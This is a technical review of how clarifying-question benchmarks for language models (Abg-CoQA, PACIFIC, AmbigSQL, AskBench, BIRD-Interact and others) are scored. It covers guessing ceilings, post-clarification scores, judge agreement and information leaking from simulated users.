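Chen and colleagues test each Abg-CoQA request against every recorded goal. They remove the recorded clarifying questions from the prompt so that the system has to write its own. Each run starts with a new reply from the system and a simulated user with a different goal.

Testing against a single goal would reward lucky guesses. PACIFIC records one goal for each ambiguous request. For IMFT that goal is the 2018 figure, so a system that always assumes the latest year scores 0. If the annotators had deleted "in 2019" instead, the same system would have scored 1. If IMFT had both goals on record, the system would face one user who wants the 2018 figure and another who wants the 2019 figure. Giving both users the 2019 figure, $909, would score 0 and 1, an average of 50%.

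Picking a year at random wouldn't help. The chances of picking 2018 and 2019 add up to 100%, so a guesser averages at most 50% when the two goals count equally. With *k* equally weighted goals, the maximum is 1/*k*. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives an average of 2.21 answers per ambiguous question in Abg-CoQA, with a maximum of four. A system that never asked could match the goal in at most 1/2.21, or 45%, of the runs on ambiguous requests.

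Let *q* be the chance that a system that asks a question reaches the right answer. It scores *q* with either user, so asking beats a perfect guesser only if *q* is above one half. If the question doesn't settle the year, or the system ignores the reply, *q* can easily fall below that. For Su and Healey's trained models, *q* was 28% and 18% on PACIFIC, so both would score lower than a system that read the table perfectly and picked between two readings at random.

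Real guessers also misread tables. If a system finds the right figure with probability *c* once it has settled on a year, guessing the year gives the right answer with probability *c*/2. A system with *c* = 0.8 would score 40% by guessing and 80% by asking, provided its question settles the year and it reads the table just as well afterwards. So asking improves a system's expected score unless the extra turn cuts its accuracy by half or more. The 50% threshold applies when comparing it with a different system that guesses the year and reads tables perfectly.

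Replying with both figures doesn't beat the ceiling on PACIFIC either. If a system gives "$909" and "$1,305" as a two-part answer, DROP F1 matches one part with the goal and counts the other as zero, so the reply scores 0.5 whichever year the user wants. A perfect guesser also averages 0.5, although a user would much rather have both figures than a guess.

Embedding similarity shrinks these differences because a wrong answer about the same passage still gets some credit. If wrong answers scored 0.4 (an invented figure), a perfect guesser with two goals would average 0.7. The break-even point would still be *q* = 0.5, but the most a system could gain by asking would fall from 50 points to 30. This is one reason to expect small differences on Abg-CoQA.

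Running each goal once also affects the overall average, because Chen and colleagues average over all runs, so a request with three goals counts three times. Ambiguous requests are 12% of the Abg-CoQA test set, but at 2.21 goals each they would make up about 23% of the runs. The trajectory-level score therefore gives clarification about twice the weight that the turn-level score does, even before anyone simulates a reply.

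The equal weights are also an assumption about users. If four in five people who ask for IMFT's liabilities want the latest year, a system that answers $909 satisfies 80% of them, and asking does better only if *q* is above 0.8.

### The post-clarification score

Since most PACIFIC requests are clear, most of the trajectory-level score on that dataset has nothing to do with clarification. To see whether systems make use of the replies they get, Chen and colleagues also compute a post-clarification score. It is the trajectory-level score on only those conversations in which the system asked at least one question:

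post-clarification score = (1/|*C*|) × Σ *m*(*g′ᵢ*, *gᵢ*), summed over the requests *i* in *C*

The set *C* contains the requests on which a given system asked a question, so two systems can be scored on different requests. The one that asks about easier requests has an advantage. In the following invented example, two systems each get ten ambiguous requests, five about simple tables and five about complicated ones.

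| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on | the 5 simple ones | all 10 |
| Right on simple tables | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Right on complicated tables | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Trajectory-level score | 50% | 70% |
| Post-clarification score | 80% | 70% |

System B does better on both kinds of table but has the lower post-clarification score, because System A's failures on the complicated tables came from guessing and are left out of that score.

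Needless questions can distort the score too. If System A also asked them about five clear, easy requests and then answered all five correctly, its post-clarification score would rise to 90%.

Something like this may have happened with Gemini Pro 1.5 on PACIFIC. Chen and colleagues tried three prompts, all with ten example conversations. One also had the model reason about whether the request was ambiguous, and another had it state its choice of action before replying. These two additions improved the model's decisions about whether to ask (macro F1 rose from 81.4 to 85.1 and 85.7), but the post-clarification score fell from 49.7 to 32.8 and 29.5. The prompts may have led the model to ask about harder requests, or they may have made it worse at using the replies, and the post-clarification score doesn't show which.

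Chen and colleagues leave Gemini Ultra's post-clarification score on PACIFIC blank. They don't give a reason, but the model seems to have asked only about a dozen questions, too few for the average to mean much.

The score is still useful for examining a single system if reported with the number of conversations behind it. Comparisons between systems would be better averaged over either all the ambiguous requests, whether or not the system asked, or only those on which both systems asked. The first method penalises a system for failing to ask. The second isolates how well each system uses the reply, but may leave few conversations if one rarely asks.

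### Limits on questions

Nothing in Chen and colleagues' loop stops a system from asking forever. Two later benchmarks set a limit, in different ways.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which turns exam-style questions into conversations. The questions have known answers and come from four existing benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, graduate-level science and general reasoning. In one half of AskBench, a language model removes or blurs some details of each question and lists what it took out. In the paper's example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The listed items are called checkpoints. Questions in a sample of 50 have 3.7 checkpoints on average, whereas a PACIFIC request lacks exactly one thing. The other half of AskBench keeps all the details but adds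 false claims that the system has to correct.

A single model, Qwen3-30B, does all the evaluator's work. This judge decides whether each reply from the system is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user, with instructions to answer only what the system asked. If it is a final answer, the judge grades it against the correct one. The system has three turns and is told before the third that it must give a conclusive answer, so it can ask at most twice. With three or four pieces of information missing, it usually has to ask about several at once.

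Two further scores measure what happens during the conversation. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the user supplied every missing detail before the system answered. The redundant question rate is the share in which the system asked another question after the user had done so. Because practically every conversation ends in an answer, coverage is computed on nearly the same questions for all systems, which avoids most of the post-clarification score's problem.

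Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the questions with missing details correctly, but its coverage was only 12.4%. So it answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without learning all the missing details. Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple choice. In other cases the missing details probably didn't matter, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge sometimes happens. The highest score possible by guessing is therefore not 50% here, and its exact value is unknown. Gemini scored between 86% and 95% on the four original benchmarks, where nothing was missing, which gives a sense of the upper limit.

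The turn rules affect the score at least as much as the system's ability to clarify. Zhao and colleagues also ran a strict two-turn version in which the first turn had to contain only a question. With the same questions and system, Gemini's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 5.5%. On the questions with false claims, it answered in the first turn in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1%. The strict version is meant as a stress test, not a model of normal conversation.

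Using one model for three jobs makes AskBench easy to extend to any set of questions with answers, but the model's mistakes can reinforce each other. If the judge volunteers the patient's age while playing the user, it then counts that checkpoint as resolved when grading, because it is instructed to check whether the user supplied the information, not whether the system asked for it. The two systems that scored best on the missing-detail questions were also trained on rewards from the same judge, so part of their lead could come from having learned what it scores highly.

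Zhao and colleagues had two other models regrade 50 conversations. Each pair of judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% or 98% of cases, but they agreed only 60% to 80% of the time on the checkpoints along the way. With a different judge, one of the two trained systems still scored well above the model it was built from. The choice of judge therefore affects final accuracy fairly little and coverage more.

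Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, let the limit depend on the request. Their tasks involve databases, as in AmbigSQL, but each has several ambiguities (3.9 on average in the full set of 600 tasks), which annotators introduced and matched to a piece of the correct query. In the conversational version, the number of clarifying turns a system may use is

limit = number of annotated ambiguities + patience

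where patience is 3 unless the experimenter changes it. The IMFT request, with one thing missing, would allow four questions. A test database then decides whether the final query works, so no model has to grade it.

In a second version, the system can also search the database and its documentation by itself. It has a budget of 6 + 2 × ambiguities + 2 × patience, which is 20 units for a task with four ambiguities and a patience of 3. Each action uses up part of the budget, and questions to the user are among the actions that use the most.

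| | Chen and colleagues | AskBench | BIRD-Interact (conversational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions allowed, one thing missing | no limit | 2 | 4 |
| Questions allowed, four things missing | no limit | 2 | 7 |
| Who grades the final answer | word overlap, similarity or query result | the judge model | test cases run on a database |

The BIRD-Interact limit is fairer to systems that ask about one thing at a time. But Huo and colleagues tell the system how many turns it has left, and a system that starts with seven could infer that a lot is missing, a hint real users don't give. Questions within the limit also don't lower the score, so a system that uses all seven turns scores the same as one that covers everything in two.

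Huo and colleagues varied the patience setting and found that several models improved steadily as they got more turns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most clearly. They compared these results with each model's performance on the same tasks with nothing left out, which serves as its ceiling. Results across several patience settings are more informative than a single score because they distinguish a system that needs many questions from one that can't use the answers at all.

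The two versions of the benchmark also ranked the models differently. GPT-5 was the worst of seven models on the first part of each task in the conversational version, with 14.5% correct, and the best in the version with tools, with 29.2%. The tools explain some of this difference, since they let a model find things out without asking.

To find out why GPT-5 did so badly in conversation, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification exchanges between two better-scoring models and the simulated user, and let it write only the final query. Its success rate rose significantly, so its weakness was mainly in asking clarifying questions rather than writing SQL. As in evaluations that use recorded histories, the model continues from a fixed history, but here that history comes from a simulated conversation. The experiment recovers some of the information that a trajectory-level score hides about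 which part of the conversation went wrong.

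## What the two scores show when both are reported

Simulating conversations is worth the extra effort only if the resulting score sometimes differs from a turn-level score. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported both scores for the same systems on the same test sets. The strongest model they tested, Gemini Pro 1.5, has long been superseded, so their results are now mainly useful as evidence about the scores.

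On each dataset, Chen and colleagues prompted several Gemini models and trained nine versions of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using each of three methods on 50, 100 and 250 conversations. Supervised tuning trains the model to reproduce the recorded replies. Naive DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it to prefer replies from Gemini Ultra 1.0 over replies from the smaller Gemini Pro 1.0. ACT, the method Chen and colleagues propose, also uses pairs of replies, but in each pair one reply asks a question and the other answers. It simulates conversations during training as well, to check whether the model's own replies lead to the right answer.

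### PACIFIC

| System | Turn-level F1 | Trajectory-level F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5, standard prompt | 59.7 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, states its action first | 65.6 | 61.4 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr, supervised, 50 conversations | 57.8 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Zephyr, naive DPO, 50 conversations | 41.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Zephyr, ACT, 50 conversations | 62.8 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
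| Zephyr, ACT, 250 conversations | 68.1 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

The turn-level and trajectory-level scores mostly agree on how the systems rank. The full results cover 13 systems, or 78 possible pairs, and the two scores put 70 of those pairs in the same order.

Much of this agreement probably comes from the dataset, where only about a sixth of the validation turns need a question. On the rest, the two scores are identical whenever the system answers without asking one. A reader who saw only these two columns could reasonably conclude that simulation adds nothing.

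Gemini, when prompted to state its action before replying, has the second-highest turn-level F1 of the 13 systems but the lowest post-clarification F1 of the 12 systems with that score.

Judging by the published action scores, this prompt led Gemini to ask a question on about 263 of the 320 ambiguous turns and about 106 clear ones, if Chen and colleagues scored all 1,982 validation turns. The answers that followed these 369 questions earned about 109 points in total (369 × 0.295). The turn-level score was also 0.042 higher than the trajectory-level score, which adds another 83 points (1,982 × 0.042). At the turn level, the 263 questions on ambiguous turns must therefore have earned about 192 points, or 0.73 each. A baseline that only filled in a question template scored about the same on this dataset. Gemini's questions looked right, but the conversations that followed them often ended in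 a wrong answer.

The same arithmetic shows that the post-clarification score can be misleading. Zephyr tuned with ACT on 50 conversations has the same action accuracy as this Gemini prompt (91.8) and nearly twice its post-clarification F1. But Zephyr asked only about 206 questions, and its answers after them scored about 118 points in total, not much more than Gemini's 109. Gemini's average is so low partly because it asked far more often.

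In a cleaner comparison, Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr with ACT on the same 50 conversations, with and without simulated conversations in training. Simulation barely changed how well the model chose between asking and answering (macro F1 rose from 81.4 to 82.2). Turn-level F1 rose by 2.0 points and trajectory-level F1 by 1.7, but post-clarification F1 rose by 7.1, from 50.1 to 57.2.

Simulated training therefore seems to help a model use the replies to its questions, though this gain barely shows in the two overall averages. Some of the gain could be specific to the test, because the same simulated user answered the model's questions in both training and evaluation. The model may have learned which questions that program answers well.

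### Abg-CoQA and AmbigSQL

On Abg-CoQA the two scores agree on 66 of the 78 pairs, slightly fewer than on PACIFIC, and some of the reversals are large.

| Zephyr version | Action accuracy | Turn-level similarity | Trajectory-level similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 50 conversations | 55.3 | 53.3 | 64.2 |
| Naive DPO, 50 conversations | 88.0 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Supervised, 250 conversations | 56.3 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

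With 50 conversations, naive DPO scores 7.8 points higher than supervised tuning at the turn level but 1.5 points lower at the trajectory level.

The action scores suggest why. The test set has 123 ambiguous and 932 clear requests. The scores are consistent with the supervised model having asked a question on about 60 of the ambiguous requests (49%) and about 409 of the clear ones (44%), so it was asking almost at random. The DPO model asked about ten questions in all. Needless questions lower the turn-level score but not the score from a simulated conversation.

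This can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised model with 250 conversations asked needless questions about as often (397 by the same calculation), and its trajectory-level score was slightly lower than its turn-level score. The published results don't explain the difference. The figures also have no reported margins of error, and every reply is a random sample, so a second run might well erase a gap of 1.5 points.

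For AmbigSQL, Chen and colleagues report no turn-level score for content, so the only comparison is between action accuracy and execution match.

| Zephyr version | Action accuracy | Trajectory-level execution match | Post-clarification execution match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 50 conversations | 77.4 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Naive DPO, 50 conversations | 72.1 | 35.9 | 31.3 |
| Supervised, 250 conversations | 99.8 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
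| Naive DPO, 250 conversations | 99.9 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| Supervised, 14,000 conversations | 99.8 | 63.1 | 60.4 |

With 250 training conversations, supervised tuning and naive DPO both choose almost perfectly between asking and answering, but their execution match differs by 4 points. The test set has 2,068 requests, so chance in which requests were sampled would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap therefore comes from something other than the decision to ask.

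Supervised tuning on 14,000 conversations raises execution match by 12 points but leaves action accuracy at 99.8. The extra data probably made the model better at writing SQL, which is useful but has little to do with clarification.

For the same reason, a higher execution match doesn't show that one base model is better at clarifying than another. Gemini Pro 1.5 with a standard prompt has an action accuracy of only 72.1, but its execution match of 63.5 is as high as that of the Zephyr model trained on 14,000 conversations.

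It is fairer to compare each model with its own ceiling, which is how often it wrote a correct query when given the vague request and the recorded clarification. This was 68.7% for Gemini Pro 1.0 and 77.0% for Gemini Ultra 1.0. After asking their own questions, they were correct 55.3% and 71.0% of the time, about 13 points lower for Pro and 6 for Ultra. The comparison is rough because each model's second figure covers only the requests on which it chose to ask.

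### Good decisions, wrong answers

Su and Healey split the outcome into two factors for their trained models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A turn counts as a final success only if the model takes the recorded action and also reaches the right answer:

final accuracy = share of turns with the right action × share of those turns that end in the right answer

| | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
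| Asked on ambiguous turns | 218 of 320 (0.68) | 228 of 320 (0.71) |
| Right answer after asking | 62 of 218 (0.28) | 41 of 228 (0.18) |
| Final accuracy on ambiguous turns | 0.68 × 0.28 = 0.19 | 0.71 × 0.18 = 0.13 |
| Right answer after answering a clear turn directly | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Qwen scores slightly higher than Llama on action accuracy for ambiguous turns, but Llama scores clearly higher on final accuracy. Final accuracy is stricter than the trajectory-level score of Chen and colleagues, which gives full marks for a lucky guess on an ambiguous request.

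Su and Healey conclude that answering after the clarification is the main bottleneck. That fits Qwen better than Llama. If Qwen answered as well after a clarification as it does on clear turns, its final accuracy on ambiguous turns would rise from 0.13 to 0.25, compared with 0.18 if it asked every time it should. For Llama, the same two changes would give 0.26 and 0.28 respectively, so it loses about as much accuracy by not asking when it should as by answering poorly after a clarification. Both models answer fewer than two in five clear questions correctly, which limits what better clarification could achieve.

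The two measures differ even more in one side experiment. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote one sentence for each reply in the training conversations, explaining why the assistant had asked or answered. Llama was trained with these explanations and also received such explanations at test time. Its turn-level results improved greatly, with the model asking on 96% of ambiguous turns, but its final accuracy on those turns fell to 0.12. Its final accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on clear turns and from 0.34 to 0.47 overall.

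### Do better questions lead to better answers?

Another approach is to rate the questions in a simulated conversation and check whether the ratings correlate with success. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models and 38 consultations on subjects such as mortgages, labour law and statistics. In conversations of up to eight rounds, the simulated user holds back key facts until the model asks for them. A model passes a task if it scores at least 0.75 on all three attempts.

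A model's pass rate was strongly correlated with the quality of its questions (linear correlation r = 0.87) but hardly correlated with the number of rounds (r = 0.07). Quality is the average of two ratings by a language model, one for how well the questions cover the facts the system needs and one for how logically the questioning proceeds.

The result about rounds is weaker than it looks. Most models averaged between three and five rounds, so the number of rounds varied little. When Ye and colleagues resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, the interval ran from −0.84 to 0.58, so longer conversations could matter a good deal in either direction.

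The correlation with question quality is more solid (its interval is 0.56 to 0.97), but the question ratings are also part of the outcome they are supposed to predict. In the one consultation that Ye and colleagues work through in full, the two question ratings make up 35% of a completion score, and the content and numerical accuracy of the answers make up the rest. The task score is then 0.8 × completion + 0.2, because the remaining fifth is for recovery from injected faults, and the main runs, which had no such faults, received it in full. A system with perfect answers and zero for its questions would score 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.72 and fail.

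To estimate how much this overlap matters, suppose the four ratings in that example varied equally and were independent. The average of the two question ratings would still correlate at 0.47 with the completion score, because those ratings are part of the score. The reported correlation of 0.87 is well above that, so overlap is unlikely to explain all of it. Across 1,421 individual dialogues, the correlation between question quality and passing was 0.53, and overlap alone might account for a little under 0.4. These are only rough guides, because other consultations may weight the ratings differently. Correlating the question ratings with only the answer ratings would remove the problem.

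The judge could also rate the same questions higher when a good answer follows. Ye and colleagues guard against this for the coverage rating by having the judge consider only the clarification phase and compare the questions with a list of facts fixed in advance. For the mortgage task, the list includes the interest rate and how much of the loan the user still owes. They don't describe such a list for the rating of how logically the questioning proceeds. On a sample of 100 ratings from the consultations, the judge matched human scorers exactly 94 times, so its ratings are at least close to what people would give.

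A more basic difficulty is that a strong model probably asks better questions and also writes better answers. Both scores would go up together even if the questions did nothing to improve the answers.

One test by Huo and colleagues avoids this by giving GPT-5 other models' clarification dialogues, so the clarification changes while the answering model stays the same. The dialogues came from Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini, which had solved 22.0% and 24.0% of the first parts of the BIRD-Interact tasks in conversation, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did significantly better with either set of dialogues. Because GPT-5 wrote the SQL each time, the gain must come from what the dialogues contained.

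Two other results support the same conclusion. After a failed query, each system could submit one corrected version. The correction raised GPT-5's success rate by only 0.67 points, compared with 5.5 for o3-mini, as one would expect if GPT-5 was missing information that debugging could not supply. Huo and colleagues also examined 50 failures from their evaluation and traced over 80% of them to ambiguities that the system had not fully resolved. Tasks contained about four ambiguities each, and systems asked roughly one question per task.

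The reported transfer goes in only one direction. Giving GPT-5's dialogues to o3-mini would show whether a model that asks good questions can also recover from another model's poor ones.

The models' main weakness in BIRD-Interact comes before the final answer, while in Su and Healey's experiment much of the weakness comes after the clarifying question. Differences in the tasks and the models probably explain this. A PACIFIC request is missing one piece of information, and the models Su and Healey trained were small and often misread tables. A BIRD-Interact request is missing several pieces, and the models tested on it are much better at the underlying task. Either weakness can produce a low trajectory-level score.

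### From a higher score to a better system

Suppose system A has a higher trajectory-level score than system B. To conclude that A serves people better, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The simulated user reveals only what the system asks for.
2. The simulated user answers as people do.
3. The recorded goal is the right target.
4. The order of the systems carries over to real users.

The Abg-CoQA result is a good test case because the supervised model scored higher than the DPO model (64.2 against 62.7) while asking a needless question on about 44% of clear requests. This assumes the 1.5-point difference is real, which is uncertain.

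If the simulated user volunteers information, a poor question can score as well as a good one. This leakage would favour the supervised model, which had well over 400 chances to receive a hint because it asked that many questions, while the DPO model had about ten.

The assumption that simulated users answer as people do also matters more for a system that asks many questions. The simulated user replies to every question, however unnecessary. A person whose request was already clear may respond to a question by repeating the request, answering carelessly or giving up, and any of these would give the supervised model a lower score than it got in the simulation.

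Errors in the recorded goal could favor either system. Chen and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that they treat the labels of which requests need clarifying as objective, the recorded questions as appropriate and the recorded answers as correct. They add that this can be a faulty assumption for some datasets. Abg-CoQA's annotators agreed only weakly on which questions were ambiguous, so some of the 409 "needless" clarifying questions were probably sensible responses to mislabeled requests.

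The premise about order can hold even when the other three fail, provided the failures affect every system alike. A simulated user that is too helpful to every system raises all the scores but may leave the ranking unchanged. The premise can also fail when the other three hold, because a person who gets the right answer from two systems will usually prefer the one that asked fewer questions, and because the mix of requests in a test may differ from what people actually ask. Half of AmbigSQL's requests are ambiguous, for example, so a system that asks good questions gains more there than it would on PACIFIC.

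Some evidence suggests that the ranking of systems depends on which model plays the user. In their main results, Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as both simulated user and judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.8% of the consultations against 60.5% for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 took over both roles, Gemini's pass rate fell to 34.2% and GPT-5.4's to 47.4%. With only 38 tasks, the first gap is two tasks and the second is five, and GPT-5.4 may have favoured its own style of answer. Still, the two runs ranked the same systems in opposite orders, so at most one can match the ranking real users would produce.

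## Does the simulated user reveal only what it was asked?

A simulated user can leak information whenever it answers a question. Suppose a request leaves out several items, such as the year and the type of liability. An item leaks if the reply settles it even though the system's question did not ask about it. For example, if the system asks "Which company are you asking about?" and the simulated user replies "IMFT, for 2018", the year has leaked.

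This definition depends on what a question is about. If the question is "Do you mean 2019?", a yes or no would answer it, but "No, 2018" is not a leak because the question is about the year. People also answer this way. In one Abg-CoQA conversation about a general, the clarifying question is whether the user wants to know who had 2,500 horse fighters. The recorded reply is no, followed by a description of the force the user meant.

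### A prompt that gives the answer away

Chen and colleagues built leakage into AmbigSQL, probably unintentionally. The simulated user has the target query and must restate the request to reflect it, which is why it revealed the exact campus the user wanted in response to a poor question about listing all the counties.

The problem is that the instruction makes the simulated user restate the whole request whatever the system asks, whether the question is about campuses, sorting or something unrelated like the weather. This exchange alone would be debatable evidence, because a helpful person might correct a wrong guess in the same way.

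If the simulated user follows its instructions, almost any question could therefore raise Gemini Ultra's score from 31.2%, which it got on the vague requests alone, to nearly the 77.0% it got with the recorded clarifications. It scored 71.0% after asking its own questions. Good questions would explain that result, but so would bad questions answered by a simulated user that reveals more than it was asked.

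Leakage also affects training, because ACT rewards a question if the simulated conversation it starts ends in the right query. With this prompt, a vague question can earn the same reward as a precise one.

The prompts for PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA are safer because they summarize what the user wanted but don't instruct the simulated user to restate it. In one simulated conversation from Abg-CoQA, the user asks "What did Meghan ask?" and a model trained by supervised tuning replies "Do you mean where did Lizzie see her father?" The simulated user says only "No", and the model then answers wrongly. A model trained with ACT asks whether the user means that morning or the night before, learns that it was the night before, and answers correctly. In both cases, the simulated user revealed about as much as the question asked for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation will sometimes go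 wrong.

### A system that always asks "Could you tell me more?"

Suppose a system replies to every request with "Could you tell me more?" and then answers. It reads tables perfectly but never works out what is missing from the request. Half the people who ask for IMFT's total liabilities want the 2018 figure and half want the 2019 figure, and the system guesses the year if it isn't told.

This system's score depends entirely on which simulated user it talks to. One simulated user restates the full request whatever the system asks, as in AmbigSQL. Another answers specific questions and otherwise asks the system to be more precise. A third answers only if the question matches the recorded one, "Which year are you asking about?", and otherwise says "irrelevant". The table gives the expected trajectory-level scores for this system and some others, each allowed one question.

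| System's question (invented) | User who tells all | User who answers specific questions | User who answers only the recorded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, it guesses the year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Could you tell me more?" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "Which company are you asking about?" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "Do you want the latest figure?" | 100% | 100% | 50% or 100% |
| "Which year are you asking about?" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

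When the simulated user tells all, every question scores 100%, so the evaluation only measures whether the system asked something. The user who answers specific questions separates useful questions from useless ones. The user who relies on the record also separates them, except for "Do you want the latest figure?", which settles the year but whose score depends on whether a judge thinks it means the same as the recorded question.

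Real people fall between these extremes, and they tend to volunteer less than a language model does. If a person who is asked "Could you tell me more?" mentions the year with probability *p*, the system scores *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Testing with the simulated user who tells all assumes that *p* is 1, while testing with either of the two stricter users assumes that it is 0.

Leakage matters more when a request leaves out more. If four items are missing and each has two equally likely readings, guessing gets all four right about 6% of the time. A simulated user who reveals everything after a single vague question raises that to 100%. BIRD-Interact has about four ambiguities per task and AskBench nearly as many missing details, so both depend heavily on a simulated user who reveals only what it was asked.

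### Sorting the question before answering it

For BIRD-Interact, Huo and colleagues split the simulated user's work into two steps. A language model first sorts the system's question into one of three types, without writing a reply:

- A question about an ambiguity that the annotators listed, such as what counts as "elderly".
- A reasonable question about something the annotators did not list, such as how to format the result. A program breaks the correct query into its parts, and a language model picks out the relevant one. A question about "how many", for example, leads to the part that counts rows.
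- A question that the user should refuse, such as a request for the correct query itself.

A language model then writes a reply of the chosen type. For the last type, the reply is that the question is out of scope.

To test this design, seven annotators wrote 2,100 questions covering all three types, each in a terse, normal or wordy style. A second annotator checked every question, and agreement on the types was very high (Fleiss' kappa 0.93). Huo and colleagues then compared their simulated user with an ordinary one that writes its reply in a single step. Another language model graded the replies. For each of three models playing the user, the table shows the share of replies that the grader judged wrong or inappropriate.

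| Model playing the user | Design | Listed ambiguity | Other reasonable question | Question to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | single step | 10.4% | 10.7% | 59.7% |
| | two steps | 5.1% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | single step | 12.3% | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| | two steps | 5.4% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | single step | 7.7% | 8.0% | 67.4% |
| | two steps | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

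Huo and colleagues summarise the last column as a fall from as much as 67.4% to as little as 2.7%, but those two figures come from different models. The failure rate fell from 67.4% to 4.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 22.7% to 2.7% for GPT-4o.

Careful instructions alone did not prevent the failures. The single-step prompt already includes instructions to decline any question outside the listed ambiguities and not to leak information about the others, along with a threat to fire the simulated user for answering an unanswerable question. Making the model choose a type before writing anything worked much better than these instructions did.

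The test is less informative about whether a simulated user who is asked about one ambiguity also resolves another, which is the leakage that matters for a clarifying question. The questions the simulated user should refuse mostly ask for the correct query, the layout of the database or a step-by-step solution. A system that asks "Which company?" and learns the year has made no such request. On the two types of reasonable question, the two-step design reduced failures by only 3 to 7 points.

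Even those figures may miss this kind of leakage. The grading model is instructed to reject replies that reveal the query, the database layout or the steps of the solution, but its instructions do not mention replies that volunteer the answer to a different ambiguity. The printed prompt also contains only the question and the reply, not the list of ambiguities, so the grading model has no direct way to identify which extra details were part of the test.

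The second step can also leak information, because the model that writes the reply is still given the correct query, the original clear request and every listed ambiguity. Only its instructions and the chosen type limit what it reveals.

In the worked example that Huo and colleagues show to systems in the version with tools, a system asks how many results the user wants and what "several" means. The user replies "I want three results sorted by signal strength". The system hadn't asked about sorting, and the correct query sorts by signal strength, so the user reveals a small part of the answer without being asked. The example is hand-written and only illustrates the format, but it shows how natural it is to volunteer a detail.

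At a failure rate of 5% per reply, about 19% of conversations with four questions would contain at least one bad reply, assuming the errors are independent. The design still appears to be an improvement, and Huo and colleagues also found that its scores tracked those obtained with human users more closely.

### Later versions of the two-step design

Three benchmarks from 2026 build on the same idea, all for systems that write database queries.

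Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, first put every ambiguity and its intended reading into the simulated user's prompt, much as a single-step design would. The model often revealed readings that the system had not asked about. They therefore had the model identify which ambiguities a question concerns, then write the reply from those alone. This is safer than BIRD-Interact's second step, because the model cannot leak readings it wasn't given.

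ARCS also lets a system ask open, multiple-choice and numeric questions. If the simulated user can only reply with one of the options offered, it can't reveal anything else. Open questions leave the most room for it to reveal information the system didn't ask for.

Hu and colleagues also score the user's effort. Each token the simulated user writes counts as one unit of effort, and each token it receives counts as a tenth, so replying "2018" takes less effort than restating the whole request. The effort score slightly penalises a vague question that draws a long reply, but the system still benefits from any information it didn't ask for.

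*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to play the user. The models vote on whether a question is relevant to the ambiguity, technical (a valid but secondary point, such as the order of the results) or irrelevant. A tie counts as irrelevant. One of the three then writes the reply, always the same one for a given request and turn, so that every system faces the same user. Replies to relevant questions draw on the hidden clarification, and replies to technical ones draw on selected pieces of the correct query. Irrelevant questions get a fixed refusal, which cannot leak hidden information because no model writes it.

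A program also scans each reply for SQL keywords and table and column names. If it finds any, the model must rewrite the reply, and after three failures another model takes over. This catches technical leaks but would miss a plain "for 2018" when the question was only about the company. The risk is smaller in ABISS than in BIRD-Interact because each ambiguous request in ABISS has one main ambiguity, so the simulated user has less to give away.

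To check the result, two annotators examined 220 of the simulated user's 31,891 turns. Sullutrone and colleagues chose the turns to cover different systems, datasets and types of question, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The label was right in 94.6% of cases, and no reply gave away SQL or details of the database. Only 112 of the 220 turns were replies to relevant or technical questions, so the true leak rate for those questions could still be as high as about 3%. The 5% error rate in the labels probably matters more, because the simulated user can refuse to answer a mislabelled question that it should have answered.

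In the third benchmark, the order of the questions matters. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, study requests with two layers of ambiguity, where the second question makes sense only after the first has been answered. In one dialogue, the system first has to ask whether the user means an amount of money or a length of tenure. It has to ask whether to exclude refunds only if the user means money. A reply that settled both points at once would remove the difficulty the benchmark tests.

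In this benchmark, the sorting step also determines part of the score. Liu and colleagues report how often a system identifies each layer, and a system gets credit for a layer if the simulated user's first step assigns one of the system's questions to it. A sorting error can therefore lead to an unhelpful reply and also lower the system's identification score.

They checked the simulated user on Huo and colleagues' test set and on conversations that five database experts had labelled. The experts agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.802), so their labels are usable as a standard, but the kappa does not measure the simulated user's accuracy.

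### When only the recorded question earns a reply

Su and Healey went furthest in preventing leakage. They gave GPT-4o the ambiguous request, the recorded clarifying question, the recorded reply and the system's own question. GPT-4o returned the recorded reply if the system's question meant the same as the recorded one, and otherwise returned only the word "irrelevant".

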